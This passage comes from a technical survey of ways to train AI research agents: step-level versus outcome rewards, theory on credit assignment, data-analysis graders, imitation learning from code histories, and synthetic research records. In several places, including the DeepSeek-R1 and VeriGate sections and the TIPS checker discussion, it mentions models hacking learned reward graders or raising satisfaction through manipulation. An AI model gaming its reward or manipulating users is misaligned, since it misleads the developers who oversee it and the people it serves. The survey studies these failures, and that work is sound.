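The outcome reward model was surprisingly good at reducing bad steps. Its scores for individual steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time but with the outcome labels it was trained on only 77% of the time, so in this setting training on results taught the model to check steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally.

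In the last row, the solver wrote 96 candidates for each next step and learned from the one the process reward model rated highest. Later steps did not affect the feedback on earlier ones, much as in MONA. Judging each step on its own barely lowered accuracy, though these problems take only a few lines to solve.

The research equivalent of the face-mask solution is a paper whose conclusion happens to be true although its experiments don't support it. A developer who checks only conclusions would reward it. Uesato and colleagues expect the gap between process and outcome feedback to be wider outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can improve the result, as when manipulation raises user satisfaction. They recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

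### Choosing among many solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI found a bigger advantage for step labels. They used a stronger model based on GPT-4, harder competition-style problems and far more labels. They tested how well each kind of reward model picked a correct solution out of many, but didn't train the solver with either signal.

The labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. Every step in a correct solution is fine, so step labels add information to an outcome label only when the solution is incorrect, by locating the first mistake. The process reward model estimated the probability that each step was right and multiplied these probabilities to score the whole solution.

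The process reward model's choices were correct on 78.2% of the 500 test problems, well ahead of the outcome reward model's. On 234 questions from newer exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model scored 63.8%, and choosing the most common answer scored 61.3%. The process reward model's lead over the outcome reward model was large in calculus (86.7% against 68.9%) and small in competition mathematics (53.2% against 49.1%).

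These two reward models had very different training data. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions, while the process model's labellers mostly saw wrong solutions that an earlier version of the model had rated highly. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test, with the large process reward model standing in for the human labellers. They trained three sets of small reward models on identical solutions, one with step labels, one with the large model's verdict on each whole solution, and one with only a check of the final answer. The models trained on step labels did best at every amount of data. This shows that step labels are efficient to learn from when they are right, but the experiment didn't test whether people's labels are right.

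The researchers attribute the advantage of step feedback to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning that another one is wrong teaches a model very little. They also think the amount of data explains why their results differ from those of Uesato and colleagues. In their experiments, a little step feedback did about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better as the number of step labels increased.

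That explanation fits research, where most ambitious projects fail and a rejection rarely shows why. Lightman and colleagues' use of the labels fits research less well. Their reward model chose from as many as 1,860 finished solutions per problem, and a laboratory can't run a six-day project 1,860 times. It could generate that many proposals for the next experiment, though, and use a grader to choose one. Grading those proposals would be less objective than checking a line of algebra, because two good researchers can disagree about whether to run an experiment with a fifth random seed.

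### Why developers went back to results

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on a widely copied reasoning model, explains why the company avoided learned graders. Simple rules rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, for a correct final answer or code that passed the tests, and separately for using the required format. No reward depended on the quality of its reasoning. During training, its accuracy on a difficult American high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and it started checking its work and trying alternative approaches without being shown how.

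DeepSeek objected to learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they are open to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them to keep up is expensive and complicated. The company had also tried process reward models early in the project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that it dropped them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define, the correctness of an intermediate step is hard to judge, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking". The report on R1 adds that imitating human reasoning may limit a model to the level of its examples.

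These objections apply unevenly to research. Steps are easier to define, because an agent's work order for the next experiment is a natural unit, but harder to judge, because there is no correct answer to compare them with. Any learned grader can be hacked, including an LLM judge that scores finished papers. DeepSeek rejected both outcome and process reward models in favor of a rule, but nobody has a rule for judging whether a research paper is good.

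DeepSeek also trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of responses for general tasks, such as writing, that it had no rule for grading. It used these preference rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of training, because longer use risked reward hacking. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning and a reward for sticking to one language, which slightly lowered performance. Reasoning that people can't follow would be a more serious problem in a research agent than in a mathematics solver.

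*VeriGate* (2026) says that process reward models make learning more efficient but, like DeepSeek, warns that solvers can hack them.

### How much information a final score contains

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether final scores are inherently less informative than scores for each step. In their setting, a project consists of $H$ steps. Taking action $a$ in situation $s$ earns a true reward $r^*(s,a)$, and the final score $R$ is the sum of these rewards. Two developers want to train a better agent using the same $n$ past projects from an older one. One sees the reward for every step, and the other sees only $R$.

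The second developer can still estimate the step rewards, by finding the function $r$ whose sums come closest to the final scores:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_{i,h},a_{i,h}) - R_i\Big)^2$$

Let $J(\pi)$ be the average final score a policy $\pi$ would really get and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average according to the estimated rewards. The theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

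$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of reward functions the developer considers, one of which must be the true one, and $\lesssim$ hides a constant. The coverage coefficient $C$ compares how often the new policy and the old agent reach a situation and take a particular action there:

$$C = \max_{h,\,s,\,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s_h,a_h)}{d^{\text{old}}(s_h,a_h)}$$

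Methods that use step rewards depend on the same coefficient. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from results is statistically no harder than learning from steps, up to polynomial factors in the number of decisions.

This works because of the assumption that the future depends only on the current situation, not on how the project got there. Many projects then pass through the same situation with different beginnings and endings. For one project, the estimate could credit the extra seeds with 0.3 too much and the random filter with 0.3 too little and still get the total right, but errors that cancel in one combination show up in another.

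The polynomial factors can be large. When the error grows with $H^{3/2}$, the number of projects needed for the guarantee grows with $H^3$, so going from 5 decisions to 50 multiplies it by 1,000. This is an upper limit that better proofs may lower, but "no harder" in the theorem's sense can still mean many more projects.

The coverage assumption is also hard to meet with research data. If the old agent tried a random filter in 1% of projects and a better agent would do so in 90%, $C$ is at least 90, and the guarantee calls for at least 90 times as many projects as it would with perfect coverage. If the old agent never tried one, there is no guarantee. Agents that stop at their first positive result, like the careless one in the filtering example, produce this kind of data. Step rewards for the same projects wouldn't fix that, but an expert can also grade a random filter that an agent proposed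 but never ran. The theorem doesn't cover this because both of its developers learn from the same completed projects.

Situations also have to recur. Jia and colleagues point out that for a language model whose situation is all the text so far, covering each step amounts to covering each whole trajectory. Suppose a better policy is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of 50 turns. If situations recur and don't depend on earlier choices, the better policy is only twice as likely to produce any given correct step. If every history is unique, it is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, times as likely to produce the whole correct trajectory. Research agents are close to the second case, because no two projects produce the same logs. A short summary such as "baseline reproduced, gain holds across five seeds" could make situations recur, since it could describe hundreds of projects,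 but it would have to keep everything that matters for what comes next.

The theorem is a good answer to the claim that final scores can't in principle teach a system which steps were good. It applies well to games, and perhaps to families of very similar experiments. It is little help to a developer with a few hundred varied research projects, and it assumes that the final score is the right one.

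Jia and colleagues' other main result concerns step rewards calculated from replays. They prove that rewarding each decision by the change in the estimated chance of success (the advantage) leads to the best policy, whichever policy does the replays. Rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse one. In this invented example, an agent has two decisions to make and a 50% chance of success at the start:

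| First decision | Chance after it, if the current agent carries on | Chance after the best second decision | Total reward from chances | Total reward from changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write up the gain | 60% | 60% | 1.2 | +0.1 |
| Ask why removing data helps | 40% | 70% | 1.1 | +0.2 |

Asking the question is the better choice because it can lead to a 70% chance of success. Adding up the chances of success at each step favours the write-up, because its early lead counts twice. Adding up the changes in that chance ranks the two choices correctly, even though the current agent handles the question badly and the first decision loses 0.1. That loss is harmless only if training credits the first decision with the later gain of 0.3.

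### Data analysis

Data analysis is closer to research than mathematics is, because an agent has to explore files it hasn't seen and can get a wrong result from code that runs without errors. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) first tested three existing process reward models on data analysis. A large language model made several attempts at each question from the DABStep benchmark, and each reward model picked the attempt it rated highest. None of them did better than taking the most common answer.

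The reward models made two kinds of mistake. They missed silent errors, where the code runs but the result is wrong. In one case, an agent said it had drawn a 5.5-kilometre risk zone on a deforestation map. The program saved the image without an error, but the zone was missing, and the reward model still marked the step correct. The models also gave low scores to useful exploration, such as guessing a column name and learning about the file from the error message, even in attempts that went on to reach the right answer.

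When one 7-billion-parameter mathematics reward model picked from 16 attempts instead of 4, accuracy in the main DABStep test fell from 29.6% to 24.0%. A larger set of attempts is more likely to include one with an error that the grader scores highly. A laboratory that used a poor grader to choose among hundreds of research proposals would have the same problem.

Qiu and colleagues built a grader, DataPRM, with 4 billion parameters. Before scoring a step, it can run code on the data and call tools that read documents and images. It gives 1 to a correct step, 0 to an error the agent can't recover from, and 0.5 to a mistake that produces useful feedback, such as using the wrong column name. Other language models labeled the steps in its training data. In 100 spot checks, these labels agreed with human experts 86% of the time.

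DataPRM's gains were consistent but small. When choosing among 16 attempts, it scored 40.9% on DABStep, compared with 38.0% for the most common answer and 39.8% when the much larger model that wrote the attempts also judged them. Removing the half marks lowered DataPRM's score to 39.8%, and a version that couldn't run code or give half marks scored 38.9%. On a second benchmark, the attempts DataPRM chose solved 20 of 78 tasks, compared with 18 for the most common answer.

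The comparison that matters most here is the one with reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using either the outcome alone or this mixture for an attempt with $T$ steps:

$$r = 0.5\, r_{\text{outcome}} + 0.5 \times \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{\text{step}}(t)$$

If DataPRM's score for the last step disagrees with the outcome, the outcome replaces it. An attempt that scores 1, 0.5, 1 and 1 on its first four steps and then gets the wrong answer receives a total reward of 0.35. An attempt with three bad steps in the middle that reaches the right answer by luck receives 0.7. The lucky attempt still gets the higher reward, but the gap is smaller than it would be if only the outcome counted.

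Training on a mixture of step scores and outcomes reached 78.7% and 64.8% on two data-analysis benchmarks, beating training on outcomes alone on both. In the outcome-only run, the model's output became much less varied after about 200 training steps and its reward stopped rising, while the run with step scores kept improving.

The method averages the step scores into one number per attempt, and GRPO gives every token in the attempt the same credit, so this result doesn't show that crediting individual decisions helps. The benefit may come from having finer scores. Each group contained only four attempts. If a model gets 80% of its answers right, all four attempts are right or all four are wrong in 41% of groups, and the model then learns nothing from a right-or-wrong reward. Step scores can still distinguish between those attempts. A fine-grained score for the final report might have done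 the same, but the experiment didn't include one.

The experiment also didn't test step feedback on its own. These tasks have known answers, and Qiu and colleagues left out tasks that involve training models, which make up much of machine-learning research.

### Learning to find bad steps from results

Uesato and colleagues' outcome reward model learned to check steps by accident. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) set out to produce this effect deliberately in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. Their method is called TIPS, as is the unrelated turn-level reward method of Xie and colleagues. Fan and Cong's TIPS trains a checker, but no agent learns from the checker's verdicts.

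The checker reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and gives a verdict on the whole solution. It gets a reward of 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. Nobody grades its step labels, but reasoning that finds the real mistake is more likely to lead to the right verdict, so training reinforces that reasoning.

Fan and colleagues trained checkers on about 3,200 mathematics solutions labelled only as right or wrong, then tested whether they could find the first error in new solutions. One 4-billion-parameter model improved from 63.8 to 77.7 on a 100-point scale, and a version built for longer reasoning improved from 60.3 to 85.2. A published 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' human step labels scored 56.5, though it started from an older base model. A checker that had to give its labels without reasoning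 first gained almost nothing from the training.

The same two models' accuracy at finding the first error rose much less on agent tasks such as web research and customer service, from 42.5% to 45.0% for one and from 43.7% to 49.1% for the other. The scales differ, so the gains aren't exactly comparable. An 8-billion-parameter model improved from 41.5% to 46.0% overall but got worse on one of the four sets of tasks.

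Fan and colleagues have a formula that helps explain the difference. Let $D$ be whether the attempt really succeeded, $Y$ the true verdicts on its steps, $X$ what the checker takes in before reasoning, $Z$ its written reasoning, and $P_e$ how often its final verdict is wrong. Then

$$I(Z;Y\mid X) \;\ge\; H(D\mid X) - H_b(P_e) - H(D\mid Y,X)$$

The left side is the number of bits of information the reasoning gives about the steps. On the right, $H(D\mid X)$ is how uncertain the outcome is before reasoning, $H_b(P_e)$ is the loss from wrong verdicts, and $H(D\mid Y,X)$ is how uncertain the outcome remains when someone knows which steps were good.

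Suppose that before any reasoning, success and failure are equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and that the checker's verdicts are right 90% of the time, which leaves 0.47 bits. In mathematics, knowing the steps might settle the outcome with 98% confidence, which leaves 0.14 bits. The reasoning must then contain at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.14 = 0.39 bits of information about the steps. In research, good decisions might lead to success only 70% of the time, which leaves 0.88 bits. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the steps, even though the checker is just as accurate.

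The careful agent's project shows why research looks like the second case. All five of the agent's decisions were good, but the filtering rule still failed. A checker rewarded for predicting whether projects produce positive results would learn to give the random filter a low score.

A checker can also learn to predict the outcome without properly checking the steps. One older model in the study got steadily better at verdicts on whole solutions, while its ability to find the first error peaked early and then declined. A developer without step labels could miss this decline. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping training when verdict accuracy levels off and the checker's responses start getting shorter.

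### Whole research projects

None of these experiments trained an agent on whole research projects with step labels from human researchers. Lightman and colleagues used human labels, but only for short mathematics solutions. Qiu and colleagues used an agent that explored real data, but models wrote the labels. *BioPRM* (2026) applies step labels to natural science, using a model that evaluates each step of a biological protocol (a written plan for an experiment). Faraday's turn weights come from a language model that is given the outcome of each attempt.

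A fair test would train copies of one base agent on the same set of projects, using results alone, researchers' step labels alone, or both. It would measure the reasoning separately from the conclusions, as Uesato and colleagues did, because measuring only the conclusions would have shown no difference in their study. Different researchers would have to write the labels and judge the reasoning. Otherwise, the agent trained on step labels would have an advantage from having learned the judges' preferences.

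By the earlier calculation, detecting a ten-point rise in the success rate takes about 385 projects per agent, or 1,155 for three agents. With six-day projects and 100 running at a time, the final evaluation alone in such a test would take about ten weeks of continuous computing after training.

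## Learning from researchers' recorded work

Researchers make thousands of decisions that nobody grades, and many of these leave a record in code repositories, notebooks and logs. Developers can train an agent on these records to capture researchers' judgement without asking anyone to review the agent's proposals. But the agent then has to handle situations created by its own decisions, which may differ from those the researchers faced in their own projects.

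### Copying one decision at a time

For a project with $T$ recorded decisions, the loss in imitation learning is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$$

At step 2 of the filtering project, a model that gives "run four more seeds" a probability of 20% has a loss of 1.61 on that decision. If training raises the probability to 60%, the loss falls to 0.51. The update has the same form as the GRPO update, except that every recorded decision gets a multiplier of 1 instead of an advantage. So training makes whatever the researcher did more likely, including mistakes, regardless of how the project ended.

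### How small errors grow

During training, the model works only from situations that a researcher reached, but afterwards it has to work from the results of its own decisions. Suppose it skips the baseline at step 1, which no researcher in its training data did. At step 2 it has a gain of 1.4 points over a number that nobody has checked, and its training data contains no example of what to do about that, so a second mistake is more likely than the first one was.

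Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell put a limit on the damage in 2010. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of situations, among those the demonstrator reaches, in which the imitator chooses differently, and let each decision cost at most 1. If $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator and $\hat\pi$ the imitator, then

$$\text{cost}(\hat\pi) \le \text{cost}(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

A mistake at decision $t$ can spoil that decision and all the later ones, at most $T-t+1$ decisions in total. In the worst case, all the mistakes fall on the first decision. Because $\varepsilon$ is an average over $T$ decisions, the chance of a mistake there is $T\varepsilon$, and the mistake spoils all $T$ decisions.

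Project length has a large effect even when mistakes are spread evenly. An imitator that has a 2% chance of erring at each decision and never recovers from an error spoils an average of 0.29 decisions in a project of 5 and 18.8 in a project of 50, about 65 times as many in a project ten times as long. If it recovered immediately after each error, the averages would be only 0.1 and 1.

Many research mistakes are recoverable. An agent that forgot the baseline can still run it later, but its training data may contain nothing that prompts it to. Ross, Bagnell and Geoffrey Gordon proposed a remedy, DAgger, in 2011. The developer lets the imitator run, asks an expert what they would have done in each situation it reached, adds the answers to the training data, trains again and repeats. The extra loss then grows roughly as $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the largest loss from one mistake if the expert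 takes over right after it, and $\varepsilon$ now counts disagreements in the situations the imitator itself reaches. With $u = 3$, an error rate of 2% loses about 3 decisions out of 50, whereas the earlier bound allows the loss of all 50.

For a research agent, DAgger resembles the expert feedback on single decisions described earlier, except that the expert supplies a better decision instead of a grade. It also brings back the cost of experts, which using the records was meant to avoid.

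An easier remedy is to learn from records that contain mistakes and their corrections. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested this form of imitation learning (also called behavioural cloning) on work such as tracking animals in video and tracing neurons through microscope images. Such annotation is laborious (mapping one fly's brain took 33 person-years even with the best automation), and developers usually train models only on the finished labels. The researchers built nine artificial annotation tools and a virtual annotator that explores, makes mistakes and corrects them, then trained models to copy its clicks and movements.

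The models learned to operate the tool before they learned to make the decisions that matter for the task. They made fewer mistakes than the virtual annotator and could still correct the ones they made. Simple classifiers found a representation of "a mistake has happened" in the models' internal activations, and it carried over between tasks. Models already trained on several tasks could learn a new one efficiently, while models starting from scratch failed entirely. The same method traced real neurons in images of human brain tissue with up to 95% accuracy.

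This is encouraging for imitation, but an annotator's mistake is usually visible on the screen, while a mistake in research may take weeks to show. The record has to include both the mistake and how the researcher corrected it.

### From commits to decisions

Code histories record some failed attempts. Most programmers save successive versions of their code with Git. Each saved version, called a commit, includes a date, a short message and the exact changes. In *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) used these histories to build ResearchTrails, a dataset of research decisions.

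They started with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS 2022 to 2025 and found matching code repositories for about 5,000. They kept the 677 repositories that showed a period of development before the paper appeared, which required at least five commits over at least 30 days and at least two commit messages that mention research work.

A language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then read each repository's commits in date order, with only the paper's title and abstract to help it identify relevant changes. It classified each commit as irrelevant, as supporting or revising a decision it had already listed, as starting a new decision, or as containing several. It left unclear commits unclassified until later ones made them clear. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a change to a model's routing code, an update to the training script and a new plot count as a single decision to try a new router.

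The pipeline requires excerpts from the code changes as evidence for every decision. It discards any excerpt that doesn't match the stored code exactly, and any decision left without evidence. It also labels each decision as retained if it was still in effect at the end of the history, superseded if a later decision that does the same job replaced it, or abandoned if it disappeared without a clear successor. The label for a superseded decision must include its replacement.

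Gong and colleagues dropped repositories with fewer than five decisions, which left 599 projects and 13,271 decisions, with a median of 15 per project. About 51% of the decisions concern experiments, 39% the method itself and 9% ablations, which test how much one setting or component matters. About 76% were retained, 12% superseded and 12% abandoned.

One of these projects speeds up language and image models by merging tokens that carry similar information. In March 2024 its researchers changed the formula that ranks text tokens by redundancy, in a way that couldn't alter the ranking. In April they switched from merging redundant text tokens to deleting them, and five weeks later they switched back. A model trained to imitate this record would learn to copy all three changes.

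ResearchTrails mostly leaves out the results that prompted these changes. The pipeline strips the outputs from notebooks and stores only basic facts about log files, such as their size. A model trained on the dataset gets the earlier decisions as input. From the filtering project, it would learn that someone tried a random filter and then removed the rule, but not that random deletion had produced 1.2 of the 1.4 points. It could therefore learn to drop things after a control without learning when to drop them.

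### Predicting the next move

Gong and colleagues tested whether these histories help a model predict what researchers do next. They gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, the first one, two or three decisions from each of 134 held-out projects and asked it for the next one. An LLM judge scored each prediction against the real decision from 0 to 4, with up to 2 points for acting on the same part of the project and up to 2 for doing the same thing to it. Details such as the exact batch size didn't count.

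Some versions of the test included examples from 19 other projects. Others included a skill, meaning a written guide that Claude Opus 5 had distilled from either those projects' decisions or their final papers. These are the averages over the three lengths of history:

| Help given to the model | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 1.33 |
| All 19 projects as examples | 1.34 |
| Two random projects | 1.24 |
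| The two most similar projects | 1.44 |
| Guide distilled from the final papers | 1.33 |
| Guide distilled from the decisions, in shuffled order | 1.35 |
| Guide distilled from the decisions, in the right order | 1.62 |

The guide based on the decisions beat the guide based on the final papers by 0.286 and no help by 0.290. Shuffling the decisions within each project removed almost all of the gain, so the order of the decisions contains information that a finished paper doesn't. The guide based on the decisions also came first when Opus 5 was the judge.

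They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on 375 examples from the openings of 125 projects. The untrained model scored 1.03. Three passes of imitation training raised the score to 1.20. Further passes kept raising the probability the model assigned to the real next decision in held-back projects, but the decisions it wrote got no closer to the real ones.

Training then switched to reinforcement learning. For each opening, the model wrote eight proposals, the judge scored each for similarity to the researchers' real decision, and GRPO made the higher-scoring ones more likely. This raised the score to 1.51. The reward resembles an approval reward, because it requires no experiment and doesn't depend on later results. The same judge supplied the rewards and scored the final test, but the score also rose with Opus 5 as the judge, from 1.33 after imitation to 1.64 at the end of training.

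### What a match is worth

These scores are low. Gong and colleagues checked their judge with decisions written for the purpose. Paraphrases of the real decision scored 4.00, decisions that did something similar to a neighbouring part of the project 2.39, and unrelated decisions 0.10. The best average in the test was 1.62, below the score for neighbouring decisions, though it could also come from perfect matches in 40% of cases and complete misses in the rest. The scale is also generous to half-right answers. If the researchers replaced the optimiser and the model proposes replacing the tokenizer, the model gets 2 points because the type of change is right.

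The winning guide also looks more like a set of forecasting tips than advice on research. It says that a project with data but no metric will probably define a metric next, and that when in doubt, the model should predict another decision of the same kind as the last one. It advises keeping the details vague, which doesn't lower the score because details aren't scored. It also advises against predicting a comparison with outside work unless the project has already mentioned one. This helps in guessing the next commit but would be poor advice for a research agent. Some of the 0.29 gain therefore reflects how well a model has learned the usual order of work in a NeurIPS repository.

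A decision that matches the researcher's can still be wrong. Almost a quarter of the recorded decisions were later superseded or abandoned, and an agent gets the same reward for matching those. Suppose a researcher extended the experiment from one seed to five after the first filtered run. An agent that proposes three seeds would probably get full reward, since the number is a detail. An agent that goes straight to the random filter would get less, although its experiment is a stricter test of the rule. Gong and colleagues use similarity because they regard evaluating an arbitrary research decision as an open problem. The section on current methods covers whether this kind of reward discourages new ideas.

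The test shows that researchers' early moves are partly predictable from other people's projects, and that a small model can learn the pattern from a few hundred examples. It is weak evidence about long projects, because the model always continued from the researchers' decisions rather than its own, so its errors could not compound.

Guides based on patterns that recur across projects may be more useful. Gong and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra look for such patterns, one of which is to build a small, simple problem when several mechanisms could explain a result. In two simulated conversations, guides based on these patterns led GPT-5.6 Sol to suggest finding out which component was failing before trying a fix. Testing whether this improves research would require giving the guide to half of a set of agents, letting them all finish their projects, and comparing how many conclusions hold up in each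 half.

### Training more on the steps that matter

Most of a research record is routine work. In the ResearchTrails repositories, 57% of the commits had nothing to do with any research decision, and the pipeline removed them. An agent's complete log has not been filtered this way, and a developer who trains on it with the plain imitation loss gives every token the same weight, as GRPO does.

*AREX* (2026), a report from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, describes one way round this for agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web. The agents learned from stronger models, not from people. The team first trained them on complete records of successful searches, then used simple rules to pick out key steps:

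- the first action that brings in evidence for the answer after several exploratory ones
- the first step that rejects a wrong candidate and changes direction
- the steps at which the agent condenses its findings and open questions into a note that replaces its earlier history.

The average loss per token was 0.232 on ordinary steps and between 0.277 and 0.300 on the key ones. This means that the model typically gave the right next token a probability of about 79% on ordinary steps and 74% to 76% on key steps. It had learned the routine better than the decisions. The team therefore trained again on the set $\mathcal{K}$ of key steps alone:

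$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{key}} = -\mathbb{E}_{s \sim \mathcal{K}}\Big[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_{k=1}^{|s|} \log \pi_\theta(a_k \mid c_k)\Big]$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of tokens in step $s$, and $c_k$ is everything that came before token $a_k$. The model still reads the whole history up to the step, but only the step's tokens count towards the loss. Dividing by $|s|$ gives short steps as much weight as long ones.

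The finished agent answered 82.5% of the questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When the team spent the same amount of extra training on random steps from the same records, the agent answered 74.1%. The team's reinforcement learning also favoured key steps, and replacing it with standard GRPO lowered the score much less, by 3.1 points.

This is strong evidence that the choice of steps matters in imitation, at least for web search. However, like the search rewards described earlier, the rules for finding key steps require knowing the right answer in advance, and the team used only records that reached it. For original research, the nearest equivalent in a code history may be the points where a researcher changed course by replacing or dropping an earlier decision.

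### Records that keep the reasons

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* proposes a richer record, the Research Progress Graph, with eight kinds of entry: research questions, idea updates, insights, challenges, literature searches, literature, plans for code and experiments, and results. Each link between entries records its place in the order of events and the reasoning that connects them. In the filtering project, the result "a random filter gains 1.2 points" would lead to the insight "it hardly matters which documents go" and then to the idea update "drop the rule". The second link would record the reasoning that a selection rule is pointless if random selection does nearly as well.

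The paper's main example is a project from around 2019 on writing text from tables with only a few hundred training examples. The researchers' first network copied values from the tables reasonably well but wrote ungrammatical sentences. They concluded that copying is easy to learn from little data but language is not, and looked for another source of language skill. Pre-trained language models had just come out. When the researchers reread the paper behind their first network, they realised that the network switches between a language part and a copying part, so they could replace the language part with a pre-trained model and keep the rest. A code history would show that the model changed, but not why they kept the copying part.

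Reasons like these are hard to recover later. Papers rarely give the order of events, only the researchers know why they did things, and psychologists have found that people have poor access to their own past reasoning. Dates and code versions can confirm the order but not the reasons. The paper therefore recommends recording the graph while the project runs. It has eight examples so far, enough to illustrate the format but far too few for training. The people who did the work annotated or confirmed four of them, and the other four come from published papers, reports and blog posts.

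Another approach is to record researchers at work. In *ScholaWrite2.0*, Le describes a pilot at the University of Minnesota in which three researchers with different levels of experience each recorded two sessions of one to two hours on the same ongoing project. Afterwards they wrote down their goals and challenges. The plan is to label the sessions at three levels: the action, the strategy behind it and the goal it serves. For example, the action might be "starts four training runs", the strategy "rule out luck" and the goal "find out whether the filter works". Reflections written soon after a session should be more reliable than memories of a project that ended years ago, though they are still written after the fact. The pilot covers at most 12 hours of work, and Le says the labelling and analysis are still to come.

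A ledger needs less effort from the researcher. *Research Ledger Lite*, which an AI agent wrote and Shiro Takagi edited, allows seven types of event: claims, evidence, experiments, decisions, failures, changes of belief and finished products such as papers. Each event must point to something a reader could inspect, such as a commit or an output file. The ledger chains entries cryptographically so that later edits can be detected. An entry recording a change of belief must name the earlier belief and the evidence that changed it, so the ledger keeps some of the researcher's reasons, but not those that exist only in the researcher's head.

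The trial run used an AI agent's project, not a person's. The ledger reduced 733 raw events to 38, including 12 claims, 9 pieces of evidence, 7 experiments and 5 decisions. According to the agent's write-up, some of the experiments were failed reproductions that were recorded as failure events, but its breakdown of the 38 lists no failures. Even when a ledger has a category for failures, whether they appear there depends on how the person or program filling it in classifies them.

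AI agents log everything by default, so records of their work are much easier to collect. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* contains 558 of them, covering 124 scientific tasks, with the reasoning, tool calls and errors at each step. The three leading models it compares had similar success rates, 84% to 89%, but Claude Opus 4.6 made 2.5 errors per task and GPT-5.4 only 0.08. Such records help researchers find out how agents go wrong, but a model that imitates them will also pick up the agents' habits, such as settling on the first promising result.

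### Records of research that nobody did

If real records are scarce, a developer can have a language model write plausible ones. *IdeaTrail* (Guo, 2026) presents 1,170 records of how a research proposal might have come about, each constructed by working backwards from a paper or proposal that people selected.

Guo uses two models to reconstruct the steps that led to a finished proposal. Guo points out that many different paths lead to the same proposal, and that a model that has read the proposal uses information from it too early. For example, it might search for a paper by its full title before anything has mentioned that paper. The Generator therefore has only a broad opening question, its own steps so far and search tools that hide anything published after a cut-off date. The Advisor has the finished proposal and a list of terms that mustn't appear before a given stage. It sends back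 steps that reveal the proposal too early, invent evidence or go off topic.

A typical record has about 100 tool calls. The Generator checks claims against papers, writes a synthesis, compares candidate ideas and picks one. In 688 records, the idea came close enough to the target for the Generator to write a full proposal. The other 482 records end with the idea. Each turn is labeled high, normal or low value so developers can give more weight to the decisive ones, as in AREX.

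Guo describes the process as a convention for training, not a claim about how scientists work. The distinction matters because one of the quality criteria, naturalness, rewards realistic doubt and revision. In a real project, doubt comes from results that could have turned out differently. Here the Advisor already knows the final idea, and the records end before any experiment could show it to be wrong. The records could teach an agent to read widely and compare alternatives, but not when to abandon an idea.

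Invented records can still be useful. Mooney, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Structure Liberates*, had a large language model write 120,000 accounts of research planning. For half of them, the model read summaries of a real paper and the papers it cites, then reconstructed a path from the cited papers to the real one. For the other half, it saw only the cited papers and proposed new directions. The researchers then trained eight smaller models on each half, in both cases giving them only the cited papers to work from.

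The models that learned from reconstructed paths wrote plans that an LLM judge rated 2.0% higher, and their plans for the same set of papers differed more from one another. This held for all eight models. The judge agreed with three graduate-level annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Although open-ended examples might be expected to produce more variety, the reconstructed paths probably produced more because they lead to ideas real researchers chose, which vary more than the ideas one language model comes up with. If so, even an invented path reflects some human judgement in the idea it leads to.

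The judge was rating written plans, though, and untested plans are easy to overrate. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, each with the version that researchers had carried out and an untested rewrite. A judge that read only the final text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs, and letting it look up literature didn't prevent this.

### What the records leave out

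The table compares what each kind of record keeps.

| Record | Reasons | Options not taken | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code histories (Gong and colleagues) | Missing; the annotating model may not infer them | Missing, unless someone wrote code for them | Present if someone committed the code |
| Research graphs (*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*) | In the researchers' own account | Present if the researchers mention them | Present if the researchers report them |
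| Working sessions (Le) | Stated afterwards | Present if the researcher recalls them | Present if they happen during a session |
| Ledgers (*Research Ledger Lite*) | Only the evidence behind a change of belief | No event type for them | An event type of their own |
| Synthetic records (Guo) | A model's invention | A model's invention | None, since nobody runs an experiment |

Developers can do less with a record that leaves out the options the researcher rejected. Imitation needs only what the researcher chose, but a reward model that learns from comparisons also needs a rejected option. Trehan and Chopra had to take the rejected option from a similar paper, and the original researchers may never have considered it.

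Some failures are never recorded, because a researcher may try something in a notebook, see it fail and delete it without committing it. The 12% of decisions that ResearchTrails labels as abandoned therefore includes only failures that were committed.

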